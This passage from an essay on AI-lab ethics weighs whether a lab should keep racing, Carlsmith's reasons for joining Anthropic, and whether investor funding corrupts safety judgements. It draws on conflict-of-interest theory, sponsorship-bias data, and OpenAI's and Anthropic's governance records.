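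The usual reply is that one company's choice doesn't change what the others do. Carlsmith relies on this when he says that some developers seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does. The reply is correct, but rivals' choices still matter to a lab that can't influence them, as long as it is unsure what they will do.

Suppose there are two labs. The first column of the table below comes from the earlier example. The second column is also invented, on the assumption that if both labs stop, somebody builds the decisive system years later, with much better safety research.

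| Risk of catastrophe | Rival continues | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| The lab continues | 19.25% | 16% |
| The lab stops | 20% | 5% |

If the rival is certain to continue, the lab should continue too. But suppose there is a chance *p* that the rival stops of its own accord. The risk in percentage points is then 20 − 15*p* if the lab stops and 19.25 − 3.25*p* if it continues. Stopping is better when 11.75*p* is greater than 0.75, or when *p* is above about 6%. The threshold is low because stopping adds only 0.75 points of risk if the rival continues, but removes 11 points if the rival also stops.

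More rivals make this much harder. If four rivals decide independently and all must stop before the risk falls, each needs about a 50% chance of stopping. A single rival who will never stop brings *p* to zero. Carlsmith's determined developers therefore matter more than whether one lab's decision influences another's. A lab whose argument relies on them ought to say who they are and how it knows they won't stop.

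Real labs don't have to guess, either, since they can watch one another and change course. A lab could keep working and publicly promise to stop as soon as certain named rivals verifiably stop. If the rivals are as determined as the lab believes, it loses nothing by promising. Anthropic's policy of delaying when no competitor is close is a partial step towards this, though under it Anthropic waits for the others to fall behind rather than inviting them to stop.

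*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* adds that the leading company has a special burden not to intensify the race, though it concedes that the ethics of technological races are difficult. The burden makes sense because the other companies are chasing the leader, and the leader can slow down without immediately losing its place. Anthropic could reasonably have said in 2021 that it was only following others, but that was harder to say by the spring of 2026, when its models were at the frontier.

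### Why Carlsmith joined, and what his critics said

Few people have accepted as many of these objections as Joe Carlsmith and then joined a frontier lab. In an essay published in November 2025, he writes that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or helping to cause human extinction, and that everyone who works there should face this directly. He doesn't think any developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem for us. He thinks that in a wiser world, nobody would allow Anthropic or its competitors to continue.

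He joined mainly to help design Claude's character, which he considers important and well suited to his training as a philosopher. He also wanted to see how frontier development works after years of writing about it from a distance. He acknowledges a good argument that the job matters less than it seems, because most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

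Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on that last judgement. Someone who joins an organisation usually strengthens whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one usually does harm, but a particular job can have the opposite effect. He knows people doing safety work at institutions he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to do net harm, and he has a fairly strong intuition that these people are acting rightly. He leaves open the full question of when such work is permissible.

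The distinction between an employee and a company is sound. A philosopher who works on a model's values, at a lab that will exist with or without him, is much closer to Jim's position than the lab is. But the company can't use his defence, because his reasoning takes the company's existence for granted and the company also needs thousands of people to make the models more capable. The intuition about people he knows is weaker support, since most of us easily believe that our friends are behaving well.

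Carlsmith took some precautions. Unless he is writing about his own work at Anthropic, he can publish what he likes about AI without the company's approval, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also plans to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the company's shares lose value. Glover worried that a scientist who took the weapons job would have to live a lie and would look like a hypocrite if he spoke against it. Carlsmith avoids the lie by stating his disagreements openly. It is less certain that outsiders will listen to warnings from someone on Anthropic's payroll.

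One reader commented beneath Carlsmith's essay that it reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, yet Carlsmith reaches the opposite conclusion. The same reader accused him of completely ignoring the obvious option of opposing the labs from outside, by working for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. Another reader replied that Carlsmith simply disagrees about how strong the objections are.

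It is unfair to say that Carlsmith is "completely ignoring" the option of working from outside to restrain AI development. He discusses it and supports such restraint. He answers that a pause mostly provides time for safety research, which somebody still has to do, and that people inside a lab can also promote restraint, for instance by sharing evidence of danger. But he doesn't compare the two options in his own case, which is the comparison that matters most for anyone who judges the decision by its results. He says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and then declines to explain his thinking.

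Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI safety, and says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on adding one more. His critics could respond that even if each recruit may be right about doing more good inside the company, too few may be left outside, if nearly all of them join, to campaign for the global restraint that he himself calls the clear solution in principle.

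## Why investor money alone does not establish corruption

Relying on investors' money does not by itself show that a lab is corrupt, though many critics say it does. Their claim goes much further than the concern one reader raised when Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic. Without accusing him of anything, the reader asked why he felt comfortable taking shares in the company. The reader thought that someone whose job involves judging whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a large sum by deciding that it isn't.

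### Five different accusations

A bribe comes with an understanding that the recipient will do something for the briber in return, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* points out. For example, a chip supplier might secretly pay a lab's head of safety testing to approve a model early, so that the lab starts on the next one and orders more chips. In an ordinary share purchase, by contrast, the investor openly gets a stake in the company and hopes that it will be worth more later.

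A conflict of interest does not require such an exchange. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009), the political theorist Dennis Thompson defines it as circumstances "reasonably believed to create a substantial risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as a patient's welfare. The secondary interest is usually money, but can also be promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. Suppose a manager who owns $10 million of a lab's shares must decide whether an ambiguous test result should delay a release. She has a conflict of interest as soon as she sees the result, and she still has it if she orders the delay. If the shares do sway her, Thompson thinks she has committed a different and worse offence.

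Institutional corruption can happen even if nobody in the institution is dishonest. In *Institutional Corruption Defined*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2013) compares it to a magnet pulling a compass needle away from north. He defines it as "a systemic and strategic influence which is legal, or even currently ethical" that makes an institution less effective by diverting it from its purpose or weakening its ability to achieve it. By "strategic" he means that somebody uses the influence to bring about the deviation. For example, a lab's largest investors might say before every funding round that they expect two new models a year. If the safety staff then stopped proposing tests that take longer than six months, the lab could release a model with a fault that a longer test would have caught.

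Lessig looks for an actual effect on the institution, but Thompson's test in *Theories of Institutional Corruption* (2018) is less demanding. It is met when the institution gains something it needs, the giver gets an advantage such as better access, and the connection between the two tends to subvert the institution's proper procedures, whatever anyone's motives. His original example was the Keating Five, five US senators who intervened with regulators for a savings-and-loan owner who had contributed to their campaigns. Senators are supposed to raise campaign money and help constituents, so at least some of the five may have lacked the usual motives of a corrupt politician. A lab might meet Thompson's test if its big investors could easily get a meeting about the release schedule and its outside safety testers couldn't. A critic wouldn't have to prove that any release date moved, but would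 need more than a list of shareholders to show the unequal access and explain how it undermines the lab's procedures.

In a contribution to Lessig Wiki's *Institutional Corruption*, Marks suggests that Lessig's definition may work well where nobody can seriously dispute an institution's purpose, and that Thompson's may be better where people can. People can certainly dispute the purpose of a safety-focused lab. Anthropic calls commercial success central to its mission, so it could see a sales drive as serving its purpose while a critic saw the same drive as abandoning it.

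Mission drift is an organisation's gradual movement away from its stated purpose, whatever the cause. Thompson describes a similar idea from the philosopher Seumas Miller, who calls decline without any corrupt motive "corrosion". Miller's example is a court system that loses funding over several decades and gives steadily worse service, perhaps without anyone noticing. A lab might start with one safety researcher for every three engineers, hire mostly people to serve its customers, and end up with one for every thirty, although nobody ever decided to care less about safety. This could happen at a donor-funded lab too. If investors deliberately pushed the hiring in that direction, the drift would also be institutional corruption.

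Isserow and Klein (2017) argue in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* that a gap between words and deeds isn't enough to make someone a hypocrite, since people change their minds and sometimes give in to temptation. They think hypocrites are people whose conduct undermines their claim to moral authority, roughly the standing to guide and judge others. A lab that condemned its rivals for shutting out independent testers while quietly doing the same would be a clear case.

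Warning that AI is dangerous and building it anyway is a less clear case of hypocrisy. Isserow and Klein note that speakers can avoid claiming authority by admitting that they aren't in a position to criticise. Anthropic's admission that a wiser civilization would proceed more cautiously works a little like that. But the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes another tradition, in which hypocrites make exceptions for themselves and needn't pretend anything. A lab that thinks it may race but others shouldn't is more open to this second charge. It has to show that it isn't just favouring itself, so the dispute returns to whether it is safer than its rivals.

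### The missing premise

Written out, the critics' argument goes something like this:

1. The lab takes investors' money.
2. Investors want a return, and some safety measures reduce it.
3. So the lab's claims about safety are corrupt.

The first two statements establish a conflict of interest. To reach the third, a critic also needs the premise that the money changed the lab's judgement or conduct. Carlsmith separated these two possibilities in his reply to the reader. Shares can bias what people believe about a risk. They can also tempt people who see the risk clearly to do what is best for shareholders rather than for the world.

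The missing premise is that the lab would have acted differently with different funding, which nobody can observe. A lab that sells access to its models as fast as it can might be obeying its investors, or its founders might have wanted to do so from the start. This makes corruption hard for critics to prove, but a lab that defends itself by citing what rivals would do in its absence also relies on an unobservable comparison, so it can hardly reject the critics' argument for relying on one.

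Even if the premise is true, the lab's claims could still be true. Investors might have pushed a lab into releasing a model before testing was finished, and the model might still be safe. The lab would have been lucky, and it would have been wrong to sound confident.

Thompson thinks outsiders usually can't determine whether money swayed a professional's decision by examining motives. Professional decisions involve many considerations, the people affected seldom know the decision-maker, and decision-makers don't always understand their own motives. A thorough investigation would also invade many people's privacy. So critics can rarely use motives to prove that money swayed a lab, and a lab can't clear itself by insisting that it would never let that happen.

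### When an arguer's interest matters

Introductory logic textbooks usually treat an appeal to someone's interests as a fallacy, the circumstantial *ad hominem*. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, thinks people don't really make this mistake. He describes a talk in which a climate scientist showed a slide claiming that people with much to lose from policy changes backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. When asked what the audience should conclude, the scientist answered that the critics had no scientific interest in the truth. Hitchcock later suggested to him that people usually make such remarks to warn listeners to examine an opponent's argument very carefully, and the scientist replied that this was exactly his point.

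Hitchcock concludes that bias doesn't prove a position wrong but can give a listener good reason to be cautious. He is probably too generous about how people argue in practice. The scientist's first answer went further than a warning, and so does the argument "it takes investors' money, so its safety claims are corrupt".

A reader has more reason to be wary of the numbers that go into the break-even condition than of its algebra. Anyone can check the algebra without knowing who wrote it, and it would be just as valid if a tobacco company had published it. The numbers come partly from labs' own staff, who have an interest in the answer.

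*Experts* (Goldman 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they share an interest. If three labs all say that a risk is manageable, and all three would lose money by saying otherwise, their agreement may be only slightly stronger evidence than one lab's statement.

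How believable a lab's statement is also depends on whether it serves the lab's interests. A lab that calls its rivals careless is helping to justify its own existence, so that claim deserves less weight. Anthropic had much less to gain by disclosing that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, so that disclosure is easier to believe than its reassurances. Warnings of catastrophe are hard to classify. They seem to go against a lab's interests, since few companies want customers to think the product might kill them, but many people believe labs talk about extinction as a form of advertising, because it makes their products sound powerful.

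### What the news of an investment is worth

Investor money is evidence that a lab is corrupted only to the extent that corrupted labs take such money more often than other labs do. A lab is corrupted, in this sense, if investors have changed its conduct on safety in a way that matters.

Suppose an observer is 30% confident that a lab is corrupt. Suppose also that corrupt labs always take investor money, and that other labs take it 95% of the time because hardly anyone can fund frontier work any other way. Among 1,000 such labs, all 300 corrupt ones would take investor money, and so would 665 of the other 700. Learning that a lab takes investor money should therefore raise the observer's confidence that it is corrupt only from 30% to about 31%.

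| | Bent | Not bent | Share that are bent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labs | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Labs that take investors' money | 300 | 665 | 31% |
| Labs that show a sign four times likelier in bent labs | 120 | 70 | 63% |

Learning that the lab took investor money raises the observer's estimate of the probability that it is corrupt only from 30% to about 31%, because the lab would almost certainly have taken the money whether or not it was corrupt.

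The last row assumes that 40% of bent labs and 10% of unbent ones show some telling sign, such as nearly always interpreting ambiguous test results in the convenient way just before a funding round. Seeing that sign would raise the observer's confidence that a lab is bent from 30% to about 63%. Only the ratio between the two percentages matters, so 4% and 1% would give the same result.

A second sign of equal strength would raise the figure to 87%, but only if it were independent of the first. Two newspaper stories that rely on the same former employee count as one piece of evidence. Other evidence should lower suspicion. If uncorrupted labs are four times as likely as corrupted ones to give up a large contract for the sake of safety, seeing a lab do so would lower the probability of corruption from 30% to about 10%.

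The terms of an investment are more informative than the fact that a lab accepted it. An investor with board seats and the right to withhold the next payment can put much more pressure on a lab than one with non-voting shares. Critics who cite investor money as evidence of corruption should therefore examine the contracts first.

### If the money bends every lab

A critic can accept this arithmetic and reject the 30%. In a town where everyone smokes, knowing that a man smokes doesn't help predict whether he is more likely than his neighbour to get lung cancer, but smoking still causes most of the lung cancer in the town. Taking investor money likewise doesn't distinguish one lab from another if every lab takes it, but the money may still have corrupted all of them.

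On this view, the observer should start with a much higher estimate of the chance that the lab is corrupt, perhaps 80%, before looking at its conduct. News of the investment then raises the estimate only to 81%. If the lab gave up the large contract from the earlier example, an observer who started at 80% would still put the chance at 50%.

This is the critics' best reply, and the dispute then depends on how money usually affects people who assess products for the companies that sell them. Medical researchers have measured this. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, draws on 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It reports the differences as risk ratios, where 1.27 means that something happened 27% more often in the company-sponsored studies.

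| Outcome | Risk ratio for company-sponsored studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

The figure for harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction. The reviewers rated the evidence on whether products work as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

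If sponsorship explains the whole difference, about a fifth of the favourable results in company-sponsored studies (1 − 1/1.27 = 0.21) and, by the same calculation, about a quarter of the favourable conclusions would not have been favourable under another sponsor. That is a serious distortion, but most of these findings would have been favourable anyway, so a doctor who ignored every company-sponsored study would be overreacting.

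Some of the difference may be innocent, since companies choose which trials to fund and may mainly pick those they expect to succeed. But careless methods don't seem to explain the difference. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias the standard checks can't explain. Medical Xpress (2017) lists several ways sponsors could produce it, including the choice of question, study design, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions.

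Interpretation may be especially vulnerable to financial conflicts of interest. A separate Cochrane review compared systematic reviews (which gather all the studies on a question) that had such conflicts with those that did not. Two studies gave no evidence that the results differed, but the reviews with conflicts reached favourable conclusions about twice as often (risk ratio 1.98, with a wide interval from 1.26 to 3.11).

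If AI labs are like drug companies in this respect, outsiders should trust the measurements in a lab's risk report more than its overall verdict. Checking whether the lab ran its tests properly would probably not be enough to reveal the bias. Outsiders would also have to ask who chose the tests and what someone with no stake would conclude from the same results. METR did some of this when it attributed Anthropic's low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities.

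However, the drug figures can't supply the starting probability that investor money has corrupted a lab. An average excess of 27% could come from slight bias in every study or strong bias in a few. The probability also depends on what counts as corruption. If any influence counts, it is close to 100% for every lab with shareholders, and for most charities with a major donor. If the influence has to be strong enough to get a dangerous model released, the probability could be far lower. Two people who agree about everything that happens inside the company could put the figure at 90% and 30% because they define corruption differently.

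### Influence that people don't notice

People accused of a conflict of interest often reply that money would never affect their decisions. They may be sincere and still be wrong. The U.S. National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* cites social science research suggesting that even small gifts may influence people's decisions, and that people may not be conscious of the influence. This research doesn't measure how shares worth millions affect a safety researcher, but it makes the researcher's sincere denial poor evidence that the shares have no effect.

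In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee who owned shares wrote that they had often argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and couldn't recall ever thinking about the shares while doing so. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders might reasonably remain unconvinced, but thought other pressures were far stronger, including the social environment, a secure job with high status, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the appeal of knowing things outsiders don't.

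Friendships, status and secrets could plausibly bias judgement at a lab without any investor money. That isn't very reassuring, because it replaces one source of bias with several, but it weakens the case against investors in particular. The same influences would exist at a lab funded entirely by donations, so a critic who finds biased judgement at a lab can't assume that shareholders caused it.

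Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Some Anthropic employees have pledged much of their equity to charity, and the company has matched early employees' donations three to one on up to half of their shares. But people who plan to spend a fortune on a good cause still want it to be large, and they may feel less guilty about wanting that.

Wei Dai declined to invest, so he had no stake. Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for the time being. He gave weight to what he could donate and to his own security, his freedom to choose later work and his family. He said he might give up the shares if his role or the situation changed. Another participant saw an advantage in keeping them, because a colleague who argues against a release is more persuasive inside the company if she would lose money too. That could well be true in a meeting, but it doesn't help outsiders decide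 whether to believe her.

### Whether only profit-maximisers survive

Money could also make labs' behaviour worse without changing anyone's judgement. One critic of AI companies made the case in an online essay, which argued roughly as follows:

1. Staying at the frontier costs more than anyone except large technology companies and major investors can provide.
2. They won't stake billions on a lab that might refuse to release a finished model on grounds of conscience.
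3. A lab that might refuse therefore loses money and computing power to one that won't, and falls behind.
4. So every lab that remains at the frontier behaves like a profit-maximiser, whatever its founders believe.

This is the replaceability argument applied to scruples. A lab with too many will lose its place to one with fewer. If the critic is right, "corruption" may be the wrong word, since investors who fund a different lab don't divert the first one from its purpose. But outsiders would have just as much reason to be wary of what the surviving labs tell them.

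Customers want reliable products, so a profit-seeking lab has good reasons to do technical safety research. The critic expected the profit motive to cause trouble over public policy instead, where binding rules could cost a lab a great deal. The critic predicted that such a lab would support regulation in principle, resist or reshape particular bills, and write safety policies it could drop once they became inconvenient. These predictions are specific enough to compare with what labs have done.

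Investors do put pressure on a lab, as the critic says, but taking their money does not by itself show that the lab is corrupt. Investors in a boom compete with one another and may accept terms they dislike. Seven of Anthropic's suppliers, for instance, bought shares that carried no votes. A lab with reserves as large as Anthropic's can also put up with unhappy investors for a while, though perhaps not for long, given its computing commitments.

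The claim that labs maximise profit can also become impossible to test. If a lab turns down a contract on principle, a critic can always answer that the refusal helped its reputation and therefore its profits. A more useful claim is that a lab which depends on investors can make some expensive decisions for safety, but not one that would take it out of the race. This weaker claim is plausible, and it is still bad for safety-focused labs, because leaving the race is the decision investors have the most reason to resist.

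### What the money does establish

Taking investors' money gives a lab a severe conflict of interest. Thompson judges severity by the six factors in the table below. The first three affect how likely the secondary interest is to influence a decision, and the others affect how much harm would follow.

| Factor | A mild case | A frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the secondary interest | A small speaking fee | Fortunes in shares, and the company's future funding |
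| Scope of the relationship | A single grant | Years of dependence, with suppliers among the shareholders |
| Discretion | A technician who follows a standard method | Managers who interpret ambiguous tests without settled methods |
| Value of the primary interest | The quality of one lecture | The prevention of a catastrophe |
| Scope of the consequences | One research project | Potentially everyone |
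| Accountability | Independent colleagues can review the decision | Reviewers depend on the lab for access |

None of this shows that anyone at the lab has done wrong. The National Academies describe a finding of conflict as a judgement about a situation, not about the professional in it. Conflict-of-interest rules likewise apply to everybody in the same position, so that nobody has to investigate each person's motives. A rule that covered every lab with shareholders would therefore not imply wrongdoing by any of them.

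Thompson does not think that every serious conflict of interest calls for a ban. His example is a scientist who has discovered and patented a promising treatment, and whose help may be essential to designing a valid trial. Anthropic defends its commercial funding in a similar way. But Thompson suggests that such a scientist might advise on the dose without leading the trial. Similarly, the people who build and sell a model at a lab would explain it to the assessors, and someone without a stake would write the conclusions.

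A lab should at least disclose who owns its shares, what rights the shares carry, and which of the people who judge safety own some. Thompson thinks disclosure is usually not enough, partly because patients who learn of a doctor's conflict of interest may trust the doctor more when they should be warier. Disclosure also does little for people who have no alternative. An investor who dislikes what she reads in Anthropic's prospectus can decline to buy the shares, but she would still be exposed to a catastrophe.

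Other measures reduce the conflict itself. A lab could pay its safety assessors in cash, or have them put their shares in a blind trust. Carlsmith points out that if the cash is worth much less than the shares, safety jobs become less attractive than jobs making models more capable. An independent body could also oversee the assessments, though Thompson warns that managing a conflict becomes merely permitting it unless the oversight is independent and sustained.

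Independent oversight needs its own funding. Thompson observes that reformers can ban bribes outright, but if they remove money an institution needs, they have to replace it. Drug research, for example, needs funding, but the funding doesn't have to come directly from drug companies. Nobody has an obvious substitute for the hundreds of billions that frontier labs want. Checking their work costs very little by comparison, and governments could pay for it, or collect the money from all the labs and choose the evaluators themselves.

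Even mild outside checks may be useful. *When Does Expert Testimony Improve Jurors' Decisions?* describes an experiment in which people made decisions after hearing from competing experts. Their decisions improved significantly when the experts faced a penalty for lying or a threat of verification. Less sophisticated participants caught up with the others, and small penalties and slim chances of verification could close that gap as effectively as large ones. But a company worth around a trillion dollars has far more to gain from a misleading report than an expert in an experiment, so a regulator shouldn't rely on small penalties.

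## What the record shows about investors' influence on labs

Decisions in which safety and investors' interests diverged can show whether investors have changed a lab's conduct. Holding back a finished model for three months is one example. A popular safety paper doesn't help answer the question, because investors like good publicity too. For each decision, we need to know what the lab did, what it gave up, and whether another explanation fits equally well.

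When a lab rushes out a model, the main explanation other than investor pressure is usually competition. If a lab with the same rivals, but funded entirely by a donor who wanted nothing back, would have done the same, competition is enough to explain the rush. If not, investors are the better explanation. Many decisions fit both explanations, and some fit neither because the founders would have made them anyway.

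The public evidence probably flatters the labs. They announce the contracts they refuse, but not the tests they cut short.

### How investors can reach a decision

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Outside investors have little of this power at the two leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's founders control most of its votes. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

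A board seat gives investors a chance to be heard as well as a vote. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), before its share offering Anthropic reserved one of its seven board seats for a director elected by preferred shareholders. Under earlier versions of the company's charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board, and Anthropic kept the list of those decisions secret. The director can't win a vote alone, but sees the same papers as the rest of the board and can tell the chief executive how investors will react.

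A lab's need for more money gives investors influence even without votes or board seats. A lab that expects to ask the same people for much more next year will consider how today's decision looks to them, even if none of them ever mentions it. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Verge that Anthropic's founders and trustees hold the governing power, but that the real constraint on their good intentions is "the fact that Anthropic needs money". *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reproduces her remarks.

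Some of this pressure is contractual. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic redacted the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how long it could delay a model without endangering that money. The targets mattered less by late November. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that Google bought about $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering, which cut the further financing Anthropic could request from it to $10 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two share sales, so it could afford to lose Google's remaining money.

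A supplier that owns shares in a lab can apply pressure in more than one way. Broadcom leases computing equipment to Anthropic, lends it money for the rent and has owned about $1 billion of its stock since November. Under the loan agreement, Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. Interest is 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued during a "Breach Period" under the contract, and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter. If the notes ran for five years, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

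If Anthropic paused sales of its models, its revenue would fall while interest on its debts and other bills kept accumulating. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. These obligations give Anthropic a strong reason to keep selling, but they aren't purely a result of having shareholders, since a lab funded by donations would face the same pressure if it signed the same contracts.

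Investors without votes can still decline to invest again, sell their shares, hire the lab's staff, or put another customer first when chips are scarce. At Anthropic, non-voting shares generally become voting shares when a partner sells them to an unconnected buyer.

Owning shares gives a lab's founders and staff the same kind of financial interest as its investors. NPR reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion and that its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion between them. If that total includes the founders, the other employees average at most about $17 million each, and if it doesn't, about $44 million. A safety researcher with $17 million in shares would know that delaying a release might reduce their value, even if nobody pressured her.

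### OpenAI before 2023

OpenAI's history illustrates more of these channels than any other lab's. Its founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", so they plainly thought that owing investors a return could distort their work. They also overestimated how much they could raise from donations. Backers pledged $1 billion, but the nonprofit eventually received only about $130 million.

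In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

OpenAI's change of structure seems to reflect competition more than investors' influence, because OpenAI made it to attract money it didn't yet have. A donor with billions to give could have made the change unnecessary. But the cap on returns did little to weaken investors' incentives, since someone who put in $10 million had the usual reasons to want faster growth until the return reached $1 billion.

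### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company by then, but it had no board seat and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Within three days, Microsoft offered Altman a job leading a new AI group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him, and Microsoft said it had jobs for all of them.

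The employees also had money at stake. Investors were preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him left, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the new board, which it gave up in 2024.

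The old board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, which is strong evidence that an investor with no votes can help reverse a board's decision. Microsoft's leverage came from its cloud computers, its rights to use OpenAI's technology and its ability to hire the entire staff. A revolt against a donor-funded lab's board would have been much harder to sustain, because the staff would have had nowhere comparable to go together.

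The episode is weaker evidence that investors overrode a concern about safety. Stokel-Walker notes that a later review found the board had acted over a breakdown in trust rather than over the safety of OpenAI's technology. The new board commissioned that review, so it wasn't fully independent of the winning side, but the old board's public explanation didn't mention safety either. The employees' letter also doesn't show how many of them signed because of their shares. Some may have signed because they liked Altman, feared for their jobs or thought the board had behaved badly.

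So the episode suggests that investors influenced who ran OpenAI, but it shows nothing definite about the safety of the company's models. It also weakened any later threat by the board to dismiss a popular chief executive, because directors knew how the last attempt had ended.

### The price of new money

The restructuring that followed is the clearest case of investor influence at either company. In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that let them ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, led a much larger round in March 2025 and could cut its contribution by billions of dollars if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of that year.

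In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the commercial company. It dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and much public criticism. The restructuring, completed in October 2025, made the commercial company a public benefit corporation and removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit foundation kept control and a 26% stake.

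Competition explains why OpenAI wanted the money, but not why investors made it conditional on a new structure. They wanted ordinary shares with no limit on what they could earn, and they got them, although public officials kept the foundation in charge. The investors still had real influence over OpenAI, because they could set a deadline for changing its structure.

California's agreement with OpenAI also strengthened one check, the power of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt the release of a model even if it passes the company's own safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, considers the agreement stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and she told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential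 for profits".

OpenAI has partly addressed this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, whose work on replaceability is discussed above, joined the foundation in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote. Altman or someone he designates still makes the routine decision about whether a model is safe enough to release.

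The agreement could also change. In June 2026, a critic of the structure told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its terms made a share offering difficult. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for an offering that month and later delayed the offering. If OpenAI does ask, its stated reason will be useful evidence. A request to drop the committee's power to halt releases because share buyers disliked it would be about as direct a conflict between investors and safety as outsiders are likely to see.

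### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders designed its structure partly to avoid pressure from investors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's 2023 account of its governance, explains that directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public interest, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and gave it a special share with the power to choose directors. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who worked on the design described its aim as committing the company to safety while still letting it make profits for investors.

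The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors, and it must receive notice of certain major actions. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the trust to intervene in long-range questions but not in ordinary commercial strategy. One such question was whether managers had incentives to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing them to market.

The trust's majority on the board has been shakier than that description suggests. Ewan Kingston, a business ethicist, notes that directors chosen by the trust became a majority only on 14 April 2026, seven weeks after the board had unanimously dropped the company's pause commitment. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May, and in early October loops found that the trust had still not replaced him. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, so for several months the trust's directors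 could not outvote the rest. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, was entitled to break most ties. Investors didn't cause this, because the trust could have filled the seat itself.

Opinions differ on how much the trust could do in a crisis. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as an opaque body that can block important decisions. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told The Verge that neither the trust nor its trustees have any authority over day-to-day decisions, and a former employee said they didn't believe it had "any meaningful power". Both views could be right, because the trust can replace most of the board, but doing so is a slow and drastic way to stop one model from going on sale.

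By October 2026, Anthropic's trustees were the head of a health charity, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds may be very good at noticing a financial conflict, but they would still depend on Anthropic's staff to interpret ambiguous test results.

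### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic included "failsafe" terms that let a large enough majority of stockholders change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, reasoning that an experimental structure might need repair. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders opposed. The objection was fair because the company hadn't published the terms.

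The share offering moved most of this power from investors to insiders. Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
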